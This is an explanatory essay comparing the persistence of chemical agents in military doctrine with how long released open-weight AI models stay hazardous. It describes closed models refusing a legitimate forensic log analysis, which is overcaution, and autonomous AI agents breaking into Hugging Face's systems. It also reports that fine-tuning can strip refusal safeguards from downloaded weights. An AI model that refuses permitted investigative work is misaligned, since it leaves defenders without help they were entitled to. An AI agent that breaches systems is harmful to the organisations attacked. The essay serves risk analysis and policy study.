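# Persistent and nonpersistent chemical agents as a model for how long released AI capabilities stay hazardous

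## What it means for a release to stay hazardous

Military manuals classify chemical agents as persistent or nonpersistent according to how long they stay dangerous after release. In the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations in Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Environments* (2018), a persistent agent endangers unprotected people for more than 24 hours and up to days or weeks, and a nonpersistent one for considerably less. Persistence ("persistency" in US manuals) is how long something released can still cause harm. It matters because people near a release need to know how long they must stay protected and whether the weather, a clean-up crew, or leaving the area will end the danger.

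Some AI developers publish models that anyone can download and keep, and some of those models can help with harmful work, such as breaking into computer systems. As with a chemical release, the practical questions are how long other people will have to guard against what a published model can do, and what would end that period. Answering them requires some AI terms and a clear definition of "how long".

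### Weights, capabilities and safeguards

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior. Running the model takes only the weights, suitable hardware and a fairly small amount of ordinary software, so having the weights effectively means having the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users send requests through a service it controls, while anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

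Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list seven levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to an unrestricted release of weights, training data and code. Most models called "open source" fall short of the last level because their developers withhold the training data and code. The important boundary for how long a hazard lasts is the point at which the weights become downloadable. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down before that point. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer can do none of these things, and nobody can recall the copies.

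People who download a model's weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training, which for leading models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to undo behaviour that its developer wanted to be permanent. The modified model is called a derivative, and its maker can publish it too.

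The effect of fine-tuning on a hazard depends on the difference between a capability and a safeguard. A capability is something a model can be made to do, whether or not it does so as released. A safeguard is a measure that stops the model from using a capability harmfully. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of detective novels, then trains it to decline when asked who the murderer is. Knowledge of the endings is the capability, and the trained habit of declining is the safeguard. A user who fine-tunes the habit away teaches the model nothing new about the novels, because it already knows the endings. If the developer had instead removed the last chapter of every book before training, the model would not know the endings, although a capable enough model might work out some of the murderers from the earlier chapters.

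Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to publish two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then measured what those versions could contribute to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliant versions performed about as well as open-weight models already in circulation. The company concluded that refusals are not a durable safeguard, but that losing them mattered little in this case because the models were not substantially more capable than those already available. The company acknowledges that neither model was among the most capable at the time, and the result does not carry over to stronger ones.

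An open-weight model's behaviour on release day is a poor guide to its danger. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced user could get it to do through fine-tuning. They argue that a closed model can be judged with its safeguards in place, since the provider maintains them.

### Three meanings of "how long"

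The duration of a hazard can mean how long the released thing exists, how long it can do harm, or how long there are unprotected targets for it to harm. The Joint Chiefs define a nonpersistent agent as one that "normally dissipates and/or loses its ability to cause casualties to unprotected personnel". In this definition, "dissipates" refers to the agent's existence, "ability to cause casualties" to its capacity for harm, and "unprotected" to who is exposed.

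A chemical on the ground usually stays hazardous for as long as it remains there, because it does its damage by being present. Once the liquid has evaporated and the wind has thinned the vapour, or once the agent has broken down in water, there is generally little left to injure anyone. A commander can therefore treat whether the agent is still there as nearly the same question as whether it is still dangerous.

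Even in military doctrine, this does not hold for every weapon. For biological agents, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tie longevity to viability, meaning the ability to cause disease, and note that ultraviolet light reduces viability. Bacteria killed by sunlight may remain on a surface, but they can no longer infect anyone.

People's exposure to an agent can end while the agent is still there. Contaminated ground injures no one while everybody stays away or wears protective equipment, but it becomes dangerous again when somebody walks in unprotected. These precautions don't change the agent, so they can prevent casualties only for as long as people keep them up.

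For a published model, all three periods can differ in length. A file does not evaporate, and an intact copy will hold the same numbers in ten years as on the day it was downloaded. Even if every original copy were lost, the capability could survive in derivative models.

A released model's ability to do harm can grow with age. Improvements made after release can raise a system's capabilities well beyond what the initial safety tests revealed, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, lists this as a risk of open weights. It could happen through techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to produce an answer. Bengio and colleagues report that progress in AI increasingly comes from such techniques. People who hold the weights of an older model can try newer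 techniques on it, whereas nobody can do the same to a chemical already lying in a field. The gains will vary from model to model, but a safety test from release day cannot include methods that nobody had yet invented.

Exposure can shrink even if the model doesn't change. A model that can find and exploit one particular flaw in a widely used program endangers the organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Once they all have, the capability is useless against that flaw, though the model may well find others. Thinking Machines treats the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain, because the same models could help defenders patch flaws before attackers reach them or speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems.

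Protection also arrives faster against some kinds of harm than others. A software company can send out a fix over the internet. The measures Bengio and colleagues list against biological misuse include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, which depend on laboratories, suppliers and governments. A single model can therefore remain hazardous for one kind of harm after it has stopped being hazardous for another.

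### Why duration matters to a release decision

A developer who sees a closed model misused can restrict it the same week. Tse and colleagues call publishing weights "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider all the harm that might follow, however many months or years it continues.

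The total harm expected from an open-weight model is the sum of the harm expected in each month after release, until the monthly figure reaches zero. The developer of a closed model can cut that sum short by withdrawing the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model causes 10 units of expected harm a month until defenders have closed the gaps it exploits. If they need three months, the total is 30. If they need five years, it is 600. Testing the model's capabilities on release day would give the same result in both cases, because they differ only in how long defenders take.

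The length of the period also determines how useful it is to delay a release. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as its surroundings change, and proposes widening access in stages, with defenders among the first to get it. A private head start of two months would cut the harm from 30 units to 10 in the three-month case, but only from 600 to 580 in the five-year case. Delay makes sense when defenders can end the danger fairly soon. Otherwise, the serious options are to withhold the weights or to keep the dangerous capability out of the model from the start. The harm figures depend on two unsafe assumptions, that defenders make full use of the extra time and that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

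In deciding whether a model can be released, Tse and colleagues weigh the conditions in which people will use it, the actors who might abuse it and the capabilities those actors could draw on against society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how resilient society is at the time of release. This standard is sensible, but it assesses the model only at that time, and both the model's uses and society's defences keep changing afterwards. Tse and colleagues accept that a published model may later prove unacceptable. They say the wider ecosystem must then respond, because the release cannot be reversed.

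One objection is that the lifetime of any single model matters little if people can already download others like it. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning for Inkling, noting that comparable or stronger models were already available. The argument is sound for a single release, but it depends on earlier models remaining available, so each lasting release makes the risk added by the next one look smaller. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a substantial one, even when each release seemed acceptable.

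### What open weights are good for

The permanence that prolongs a danger also prolongs considerable benefits. Some safety research, including work that traces how a model arrives at its answers, needs direct access to the weights, and Thinking Machines credits such access for much of what researchers know about how shallow refusal training is. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for biases and security flaws, and repeat an experiment on the same weights long after a company would have retired a closed model. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or a specialised job. Users can also run a model on their own machines, without an internet connection or sending sensitive data to anyone. Thinking Machines and Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, both publish open-weight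 models and so have an interest in promoting these benefits. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote independently of the industry, list much the same benefits but caution that wider scrutiny makes finding flaws more likely, not certain.

Local control of a model can also help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from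 Z.AI, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed on those computers.

The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models, including one the company had not yet released, so closed weights had not prevented the attack. Open-weight models helped with the response. This is only one incident, described by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and the company itself declined to treat it as an argument against safeguards on closed models. Its narrower advice to other defenders was to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before they need it.

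### The standing of the comparison

Comparing published models with chemical agents draws an analogy between the literatures on military chemical defence and AI governance. It is not an accepted model in AI policy. Writers on AI governance more often compare AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and is developed in large part by private actors. Most of these objections also apply to the comparison with chemical agents.

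Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not very similar. It can supply concepts for describing a problem precisely and show which policies would fail if governments carried them over. Her review covers works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it leans towards authors who found the exercise worthwhile, and it does not test whether the policies they propose would succeed. Still, it suggests a reasonable way to use the chemical case. The manuals' questions about how long a danger lasts and what ends it apply fairly well to a published model, but the answers rest on evaporation, sunlight and rain, so each has to be checked separately before it is applied to a model.

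## How doctrine classifies chemical agents by persistence

The 24-hour definition of a persistent agent comes from an appendix on chemical hazards in the manual that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 29 October 2018. In 2024, the U.S. Army Maneuver Support Center of Excellence's *Doctrine Update* still listed that edition as the latest and marked it as under revision. The definition contains no chemical test. Because a nonpersistent agent has to last considerably less than 24 hours, an agent that lasts 20 hours does not clearly fit either category.

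Other Army publications set a different time threshold or none. The *Glossary* of FM 8-285, an Army manual on treating chemical casualties, gives no number of hours. It defines a persistent agent as one that continues to do harm by staying on surfaces where people can touch it, by evaporating so slowly that the air remains dangerous to breathe, or both.

### Twenty-four hours or ten minutes

The US Army Chemical School's *NBC Decontamination Concepts*, an older training course on nuclear, biological and chemical contamination, classifies contamination as persistent if it remains for ten minutes or longer and nonpersistent if it remains for less. Persistent contamination usually needs some decontamination, while nonpersistent contamination generally needs none.

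The two lines differ by a factor of 144 because they serve different decisions. The Joint Chiefs write for commanders planning operations over a wide area, who might need to know whether an airfield will be usable tomorrow or next week, so a day is a sensible unit. The Chemical School teaches soldiers to decide whether a vehicle or other equipment is worth cleaning. Cleaning achieves nothing if the agent will be gone before anyone can start, but if the agent will still be there in an hour, the crew may touch it. The course offers its ten-minute figure "for planning purposes", by which it means planning decontamination. The figure appears in the lesson *Fundamentals of NBC Decontamination*, which draws on the Army's decontamination manual.

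Hazards that last for hours fall between the two lines, as these invented cases show:

| How long the contamination lasts | Joint Chiefs of Staff | US Army Chemical School |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Nonpersistent | Nonpersistent |
| 3 hours | Nonpersistent | Persistent |
| 20 hours | Unclear | Persistent |
| 3 days | Persistent | Persistent |

In the three-hour case, an estimate in hours would be more useful than either label. A soldier told only that the agent is "nonpersistent" might conclude that the equipment is safe to handle, while a planner told only that it is "persistent" might rule out a road that will be usable the same afternoon.

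### What the labels describe

According to the Joint Chiefs, the terms "persistent" and "nonpersistent" "generally describe the time an agent remains in an ...". They do not describe how long the injuries last. A nonpersistent nerve agent can kill someone within minutes and disperse soon afterwards. Injuries can also appear after the victim has left the contaminated ground. Blisters from mustard, an oily liquid that burns the skin, eyes and lungs, may take several hours to develop. Mustard can also cause long-term damage. *Commentary on: a review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* (Shadboorestan, 2012) discusses lasting eye disorders among those veterans.

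The same separation is useful for published AI models. Data that an intruder steals with a model's help stays stolen, whatever happens to the model. The model's persistence is how long people can keep using it to steal more.

The Joint Chiefs list nerve agents, which disrupt the nervous system's control of the muscles, as both persistent and nonpersistent, so the labels do not correspond to chemical families. Chemists group nerve agents by history and molecular structure, which is a poor guide to how quickly they disappear. *Hydrolysis-based degradation of organophosphorus nerve agents and simulants*, a 2026 review, compares their vapour pressures, a measure of how readily a liquid evaporates. Tabun and sarin both belong to the G-series, which German chemists first made in the 1930s and 1940s, but sarin's vapour pressure at 25°C is roughly 40 times tabun's. VX, a nerve agent from the V-series,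 has a vapour pressure thousands of times lower than sarin's.

The Army's labels don't fully capture this variety. *FM 3-3*, an older field manual on avoiding contamination, classes the G-series agents as nonpersistent but warns that some of them may persist for hours to days. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, an agent that endangers people for days is persistent. *Epidemiological findings of major chemical attacks in the Syrian war* says sarin lasts at most four to eight days in the environment and describes the resulting risk as short-lived. The study is about casualties and mentions this figure only in passing, without weather conditions or quantities, so it is weak evidence of how long sarin remains dangerous in a given place. But it agrees with the warning in *FM 3-3*.

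The inconsistency is easier to understand if the label is read as a forecast. "Nonpersistent" means that an agent will usually be gone within hours under ordinary conditions. The Joint Chiefs are right to qualify their definitions with "generally" and "normally", since a cold night or bare earth can make the forecast wrong even when the chemical is the same.

### Why some contamination lasts

Evaporation removes the danger of touching a liquid agent on a surface, but it puts the agent into the air, where people can breathe it until the wind dilutes it enough. A liquid that evaporates quickly therefore tends to produce a short, intense vapour hazard. One that evaporates slowly can endanger skin for days while giving off little vapour at any moment.

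Water can destroy an agent through hydrolysis, a reaction that breaks up the agent's molecules, whereas evaporation only moves the agent elsewhere. Hydrolysis can be slow, as with mustard, which dissolves poorly in water. According to *Sulfur Mustard Toxicity Following Dermal Exposure*, mustard can remain a threat for up to a week in dry, warm weather because it stays in the environment until hydrolysis is complete.

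Agents can also soak into soil, paint and other materials. The surface may then look clean, but the agent remains inside, sheltered from wind and rain, and can seep out over a long period. Shadboorestan reports that mustard stays stable for more than a week in moderate temperatures and mild wind, but that some forms can remain in soil for up to ten years before water and microbes break them down. The ten-year figure comes from an earlier review, which also describes mustard 15 to 30 centimetres deep in the soil of First World War battlefields. Agent at that depth mainly endangers people who dig, so others may be able to walk across a field while its soil still contains mustard.

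Temperature affects all of these processes, since warmth speeds up evaporation and most chemical reactions. Mustard is an extreme case because it freezes at about 14°C, and ordinary spring nights in much of the world are colder than that. *Wound Healing of Cutaneous Sulfur Mustard Injuries* gives this freezing point as the reason mustard is very persistent in cold and temperate climates and less so in warm ones.

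In the Arctic, cold can make an agent persist for months instead of days. Jackson Riley, a lieutenant who served with a reconnaissance platoon in Alaska, writes in *Decontamination in Extreme Cold Weather* (Army Chemical Review, 2026) that low temperatures may reduce the vapour from a liquid agent while greatly lengthening the time it stays on surfaces. Supply routes can remain contaminated for months because normal weathering does not remove the hazard. Riley is arguing for new cleaning equipment and so has a reason to emphasise the problem, but the physics supports the general claim.

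Cold also makes the hazard harder to notice. The U.S. Army's *Featured Article* (2026) page summarises the experience of two warrant officers, Vanessa Baker and Alejandra Gallego, on a winter course in Sweden that used live agents. In extreme cold, contamination may give off vapour only after soldiers have carried it into a heated shelter. Hardly any of it evaporates outdoors, so the time it has spent there is a poor guide to how much danger remains. Defining persistence as time in an area doesn't account for this, because contamination can leave the area on somebody's boots and become more dangerous where it ends up.

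Wind generally shortens the hazard by diluting the vapour downwind and by carrying it away from the surface, which lets more liquid evaporate. Rain can wash an agent off a surface and supply water for hydrolysis, but it may also carry some of the agent into the soil or a drain.

*FM 3-7*, an older Army field handbook, gives rough estimates of how some of these influences change persistence times. Its table assumes moderate contamination, a surface wind of 10 kilometres per hour and no cleaning. Users then adjust the listed times for their own conditions. Cooler weather lengthens them, but the rule of thumb gives no figure for this. Heavy contamination lasts three times as long as moderate contamination. Users multiply the listed time by four for bare soil and by 1.3 for alkyd paint, a common oil-based coating.

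Suppose the listed time for an agent is five hours. It becomes six and a half hours on alkyd paint and 20 hours on bare soil. If the contamination on the soil is heavy and the two adjustments can be combined, the time rises to 60 hours. The same chemical in the same weather has gone from clearly nonpersistent to clearly persistent by the Joint Chiefs' definition. These multipliers are round numbers for use in the field and are too rough for precise forecasts, but they show that the surface and the amount of agent can matter as much as which agent it is.

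### A simple model of decay

The simplest mathematical description of a fading hazard assumes that the same fraction of the agent disappears in every equal period. The time in which half of it disappears is the half-life. The Joint Chiefs use this term for radioactive materials, whose half-lives range from a fraction of a second to many years. Applied to a chemical deposit, the model is

M(t) = M₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

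where M₀ is the amount at the start, t is the time that has passed, h is the half-life and M(t) is the amount left at time t.

Suppose a deposit starts at 64 times the safe level and has a half-life of four hours. It falls to 32 times the safe level after four hours, 16 times after eight, and reaches the safe level after 24. The calculation needs a safe level because exponential decay never reaches zero. That level depends on what people will do in the area, since somebody who kneels on the ground to repair a vehicle can tolerate less contamination than somebody who drives past.

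The wait until a deposit decays to a safe level S is h × log₂(M₀/S), the half-life multiplied by the number of halvings needed. Here, six halvings of four hours each make 24 hours. Doubling the initial amount adds one halving, which extends the wait to 28 hours. Doubling the half-life, as a drop in temperature might, extends it to 48 hours. On a warmer day with a half-life of two hours, the same deposit would be safe after 12 hours. In this model, the wait depends much more on conditions that change the rate of decay than on the size of the release.

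Real liquid deposits only approximate this pattern, and the rule in *FM 3-7* about heavy contamination helps to show why. Tripling the wait in the example from 24 hours to 72 would mean 18 halvings instead of six, so the deposit would have to start at about 262,000 times the safe level, or 4,096 times the original amount. That is an implausibly large gap between "moderate" and "heavy" contamination. The rule makes more sense for a layer of liquid that evaporates at a roughly constant rate because only its upper surface meets the air. A layer three times as thick then takes about three times as long to evaporate.

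Absorption makes an agent depart from the formula in a different way. Suppose the same deposit of 64 units, with one unit as the safe level, lands on soil. Sixty units stay on the surface, with a half-life of four hours, and the other four soak in, with a half-life of 40 hours. After 24 hours, less than one unit is left on the surface, but more than two and a half remain in the soil. The total does not fall to one unit until about 80 hours after the release. If a unit in the soil is as dangerous as one on the surface, the sixteenth of the agent that soaked in has more than tripled the wait. A unit in the soil may well be less dangerous in practice, but the example shows why a rapid early decline does not reliably predict when a place will be safe.

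Radioactive fallout behaves similarly because it contains materials with different half-lives. The short-lived ones dominate at first and the long-lived ones remain. *FM 3-7* still gives a single formula for it. If soldiers have not measured the rate of decay themselves, they divide the radiation level one hour after the explosion by t^1.2, where t is the number of hours since the explosion. The level falls to about a tenth after seven hours and to about a hundredth after 49. The same formula can be used in Alaska and in a desert because weather does not alter radioactive decay, although wind and rain can move the fallout. For chemical agents the handbook relies on its table and multipliers, because rain or a colder night can change how fast a liquid disappears.

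## What protection and clean-up follow from the classification

People who come across a chemical agent rarely know at first how long it will last, so they always start by detecting it and putting on protection. What they do next depends on its class. A nonpersistent agent is dangerous mainly when inhaled, and only for a short time, so people can often keep clear until it has dispersed. A persistent agent also stays on surfaces where people can touch it, so somebody has to mark the area, keep checking it, decide whether to clean it or wait, and test it before anyone goes back in without protection.

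### Detection and protective clothing

Vapour and liquid need different detectors. The US Army's *Chemical Agents*, a chapter of the older field manual *FM 3-3*, describes an automatic alarm that samples the air and a treated paper that changes colour when liquid agent touches it. Soldiers set up the alarm up to 150 metres upwind of their position, so that a drifting cloud reaches the alarm first. In a wind of 10 kilometres per hour, the cloud takes 54 seconds to cover 150 metres. The Army allows about 15 seconds for a soldier to react and put on a mask, which leaves 39 seconds to spare. At 30 kilometres per hour, the cloud takes 18 seconds, which leaves only three.

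The alarm can take minutes to respond, which can use up the whole margin, so soldiers also have to watch the paper and recognise the symptoms of poisoning in one another. Heat and dust caused many false alarms during the Gulf War, and a hand-held vapour monitor described in the same chapter can react to perfume, peppermints or menthol cigarettes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out five levels of protective clothing for land forces. At level 0, troops keep the equipment within arm's reach. At level 4, they wear a suit, boots, a mask with a hood, and gloves. A mask covers the main route by which vapour enters the body, but troops need the whole outfit against a liquid that burns or penetrates the skin.

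People in full protective gear work more slowly. The Joint Chiefs warn that full protection can significantly degrade what a force can do, and they want commanders to treat it as a calculated decision, not a default. The longer the hazard lasts, the more work is lost. Suppose, for illustration, that people in full gear get a third less done every hour. They would lose one hour's work during a three-hour hazard and 24 hours' work during a three-day hazard.

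Nobody can wear the gear for three days without a break. The US Army's *Multiservice Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Decontamination* (2006) recommends that soldiers exchange contaminated clothing for clean within six hours, because their performance declines at the highest level of protection. A force that stays near a persistent agent therefore needs far more support than one facing a short vapour hazard. It needs a steady supply of suits and a clean place to change, and it may also need sealed shelters with clean air, where people can rest and medics can treat patients.

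### Keeping away

The older chapter's main advice on location for nonpersistent agents is to stay out of low ground and enclosed spaces, where vapour lingers. Its advice for persistent agents is that soldiers should keep away from areas heavily splashed with liquid, mark them, cover people and supplies, and avoid touching unknown liquids. Reconnaissance units should look for clean routes, and anyone who has to cross contaminated ground should wear full protective gear. Monitoring should continue for 2 to 10 days, depending on the agent and the weather.

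That range suits ordinary conditions, but ten days of checks would end much too soon in the Arctic, where Riley describes supply routes that stay contaminated for months. A fixed period works best as a reminder to go back and measure the contamination.

A large site can often keep working if people move to its clean parts. The Joint Chiefs expect that most contaminated airfields could keep operating, since the hazard area may be small relative to the installation. But some aircraft, including civilian ones under contract to the military, may be unable to use a contaminated airfield however well its staff have prepared. Commanders then have to transfer cargo and passengers at another base, so a few patches of liquid can disrupt an airlift even if they injure no one.

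### Waiting or cleaning

The Joint Chiefs count weathering, which means waiting for sun, wind, heat and rain to remove an agent, as a form of decontamination alongside neutralisation and physical removal. Neutralisation uses another chemical that reacts with the agent to make it less toxic or harmless, as household bleach can do with some agents. Physical removal only moves the agent, which is usually still toxic, so a crew that washes a truck with soap and water still has to deal with the runoff, for instance by draining it into a pit of bleaching powder.

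Neutralisation is the most widely used method of decontamination for chemical agents, but the US Army's 2006 manual describes weathering as the simplest and most often preferred, particularly for open ground and for roads and buildings that nobody urgently needs. Cleaning takes people, water and time, and the water becomes contaminated too. The manual therefore advises units to clean quickly, clean only what they must, start with what matters most, and work close to where the contamination happened to avoid spreading it.

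Both manuals divide decontamination into four levels. The starting times below come from the 2006 manual.

| Level | What people do | What it achieves | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Clean skin, then wipe down clothing, personal equipment and controls | Saves lives and limits spread | Skin within 1 minute, the rest within 15 minutes |
| Operational | Change protective clothing and wash down vehicles | Gives temporary relief from full gear | Clothing within 6 hours, vehicles within 1 or 6 hours |
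| Thorough | Clean people, equipment and work areas in detail | Lets people take off some or all of their gear | When the mission allows |
| Clearance | Clean to a standard that is safe for unprotected civilians | Allows unrestricted use, transport and disposal | When the mission allows, normally after hostilities |

The time limit for vehicles depends on their paint, but the 2006 manual contradicts itself on which paint gets which limit. Its summary table gives one hour for vehicles with agent-resistant paint and six for all others, while the accompanying text reverses the two figures. The text is more plausible, because paint that absorbs less agent should leave a crew more time. The Joint Chiefs now refer readers to a newer decontamination manual, so these times may be out of date.

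The short limits reflect how fast the agent soaks in and have little to do with how long it would stay in the area. Delay usually helps on a road, because the agent weathers, but on skin every minute lets more of it into the body. Equipment falls in between, since some of the liquid on a truck evaporates while some sinks into the paint and rubber. A commander can therefore sensibly leave a field alone for a week and also insist that soldiers wipe the same agent off their skin within a minute.

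A unit doesn't have to work through all four levels in order. If weather removes what is left after a quick wash, the crew can skip thorough decontamination, which takes a great deal of labour and supplies and prevents the unit from carrying out its mission during the process. The Army accepts these drawbacks because a unit that can take off its protective gear afterwards works at close to its normal speed.

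### Testing before anyone returns

A vehicle can still be contaminated when a detector finds nothing. According to the 2006 manual, field detectors are not sensitive enough to rule out vapour when the temperature rises. A truck could pass a test on a cold morning and give off agent at noon. The Joint Chiefs add that rubber, plastic and cloth absorb chemical agents and may release them after cleaning. For this reason, equipment that has had thorough decontamination normally stays at sites the US Defense Department controls.

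Lifting those restrictions takes a longer procedure. Specialists identify the agent, find out where it has gone and set a clearance goal. Crews clean the site, others take samples, and officials compare the results with the goal. The crews repeat the cleaning until the samples pass. People can then move back in, but monitoring of the environment and public health continues. Where agencies' standards differ, the Joint Chiefs recommend the more cautious one.

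A stricter safety standard can make the wait much longer. In the simple half-life model, a limit 1,000 times stricter adds about ten half-lives, whatever the size of the original deposit. That is about 40 hours for an agent with a four-hour half-life and about ten weeks for one with a half-life of a week. Two people who agree on how much agent is present can therefore disagree about when the place will be safe, because one is thinking of gloved soldiers and the other of children.

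### Tokyo and Salisbury

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital. Sarin evaporates easily, and the vapour had little room to disperse in the carriages and stations. Vapour from the victims' clothing also made some hospital staff ill. The urgent measures were to move people into fresh air and remove their clothes. Military chemical units cleaned the trains and stations, and the affected lines were carrying passengers again by the next day.

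The attack in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018 injured far fewer people but took much longer to clean up. The agent was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Hughes (2025), who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* that the Russian state had made it. The agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia through contact with his front-door handle. Nick Bailey, a detective who went to the house, became seriously ill, and four other people who had helped the Skripals or dealt with the scene had milder injuries.

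People carried traces of the agent around the city by touch. Norman Govan, a decontamination chemist at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, told Chemistry World that each contact passed on less than the one before, "a bit like fingerprint ink". Hughes heard expert evidence that catching the poison from a victim was much less of a risk than touching the original deposit. Even so, contact spread the agent widely. BBC News' *Salisbury declared decontaminated after Novichok poisoning* lists the places that needed cleaning, including the Skripals' house, the restaurant where they had lunch, Bailey's home, a police station, two ambulance stations and a vehicle recovery yard.

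Nine sites in Salisbury and three in nearby Amesbury needed specialist decontamination, according to *Clean up work completed in Salisbury* (2019) by Defra, the UK environment department. About 190 military personnel worked on them over 11 months, with help from contractors. They could take away any object they were not sure they could clean. At the Maltings, a shopping area in the city centre, specialist teams removed anything that might have held traces of the agent, according to Defra's *Decontamination work complete at Maltings site in Salisbury*. By Forces News' count, the military teams spent 13,000 hours on the clean-up and took 5,000 test samples, which is an average of more than 400 per site. Officials declared the last site, the Skripals' house, safe on 1 March 2019, three days short of a year after the attack.

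The work had to meet a standard for homes and restaurants, where people touch surfaces all day with bare hands, so those 11 months don't measure the agent's persistence. Govan described the contamination at the 12 sites as very low and the clean-up as highly precautionary. Some of the sites might have injured nobody even if left alone, but no one could have known which ones without testing.

The sarin attack in Tokyo took place in crowded trains and the Novichok attack in Salisbury at a private house, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of persistence. The comparison does show that persistence and severity are separate. Sarin caused far more casualties in Tokyo in one morning than Novichok caused in Salisbury and Amesbury together, but it was Salisbury that took a year to return its buildings to use.

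### The bottle

While crews were cleaning the places the Skripals and others had touched, more of the same agent was elsewhere in a counterfeit perfume bottle. Charlie Rowley, who lived in Amesbury, said he found it on 27 June 2018. His partner, Dawn Sturgess, came into contact with the contents. She collapsed at his home on 30 June, 118 days after the attack on the Skripals, and died on 8 July. Rowley became very ill later on 30 June and survived with lasting effects. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Salisbury & Amesbury Investigation* could not account for where the bottle had been between the attack on 4 March and the day Rowley found it.

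International inspectors sampled the bottle that summer. Its contents were 97 to 98 per cent pure, and later British tests found that they were highly likely to come from the same batch as the agent in Salisbury. A sealed container keeps out the wind, sun and rain that wear away a deposit in the open. If half of an exposed deposit disappeared every ten days (an invented figure), less than a three-thousandth of it would be left after 118 days, whereas the agent in the bottle was still almost pure.

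"Persistent" and "nonpersistent" describe how long an agent stays hazardous after it is dispersed, when it is dangerous immediately but usually becomes less so. The labels do not indicate how long an agent will remain dangerous in a closed container, because the processes that reduce the hazard start only when somebody opens it. Stored agent may harm nobody for months and still be as dangerous when released as it was on the first day. A downloaded file of model weights is more like stored agent than dispersed agent, since time in storage does not weaken it.

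The usual defensive steps work poorly against a lost container. A vapour detector can register the agent only after the container leaks, when someone may already be ill. Cleaning the known sites does not remove a container lying elsewhere.

Paramedics were the first to recognise the danger in Amesbury, from Rowley's symptoms. They remembered Salisbury, put on protective clothing and gave him atropine, a drug used against nerve agents. An expert in emergency care told the inquiry that this may have helped to save his life. The police knew of Rowley's drug use and assumed an overdose. Two officers entered the flat with gloves but no other substantial protection, and crossed a cordon against a paramedic's warning. Hughes found that the police had let their own view override the more cautious judgement of others, and that they were wrong to describe Sturgess as a drug user. It was easy to mistake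 the poisoning for an overdose. The hospital had also first diagnosed the Skripals with opiate poisoning, four months earlier and a few miles away.

Hughes called leaving the bottle behind "an astonishingly reckless thing to do", according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*. By mid-March 2018, the Department of Health's worst case already included deaths from contact with a container of the agent, BBC News' *'Risk of more Novichok attacks not shared with public'* reports. Another document shown to the inquiry advised against warning people not to pick things up, because this could "stoke panic". The authorities did not issue that warning until more than a week after Sturgess died, according to BBC News' *Some Novichok advice not issued until after death*.

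As BBC News also reports, a Home Office adviser told the inquiry that no change in public health advice would have made a difference. The adviser may be right about this case, since nobody can know whether Rowley would have left the box alone. But if searchers could not find the bottle, a warning was the main protection left for whoever found it. People would also have had to remember a March warning until late June, long after most of the city had gone back to normal.

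## Why published weights do not disappear

The perfume bottle in Amesbury held a fixed amount of agent and could be in only one place at a time. Anyone who has a file of model weights can copy it without using up the original. Each contact in Salisbury passed on less Novichok than the one before, but the thousandth copy of a file is identical to the first. The person who made the copy can confirm this by comparing checksums, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from the whole file.

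### From the developer's page to other people's copies

A release usually begins on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where the developer uploads the weights with a licence and a description of the model. The developer can still replace or delete the files there, but deleting them recalls the model only if nobody has downloaded them yet, and the first downloads come quickly. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

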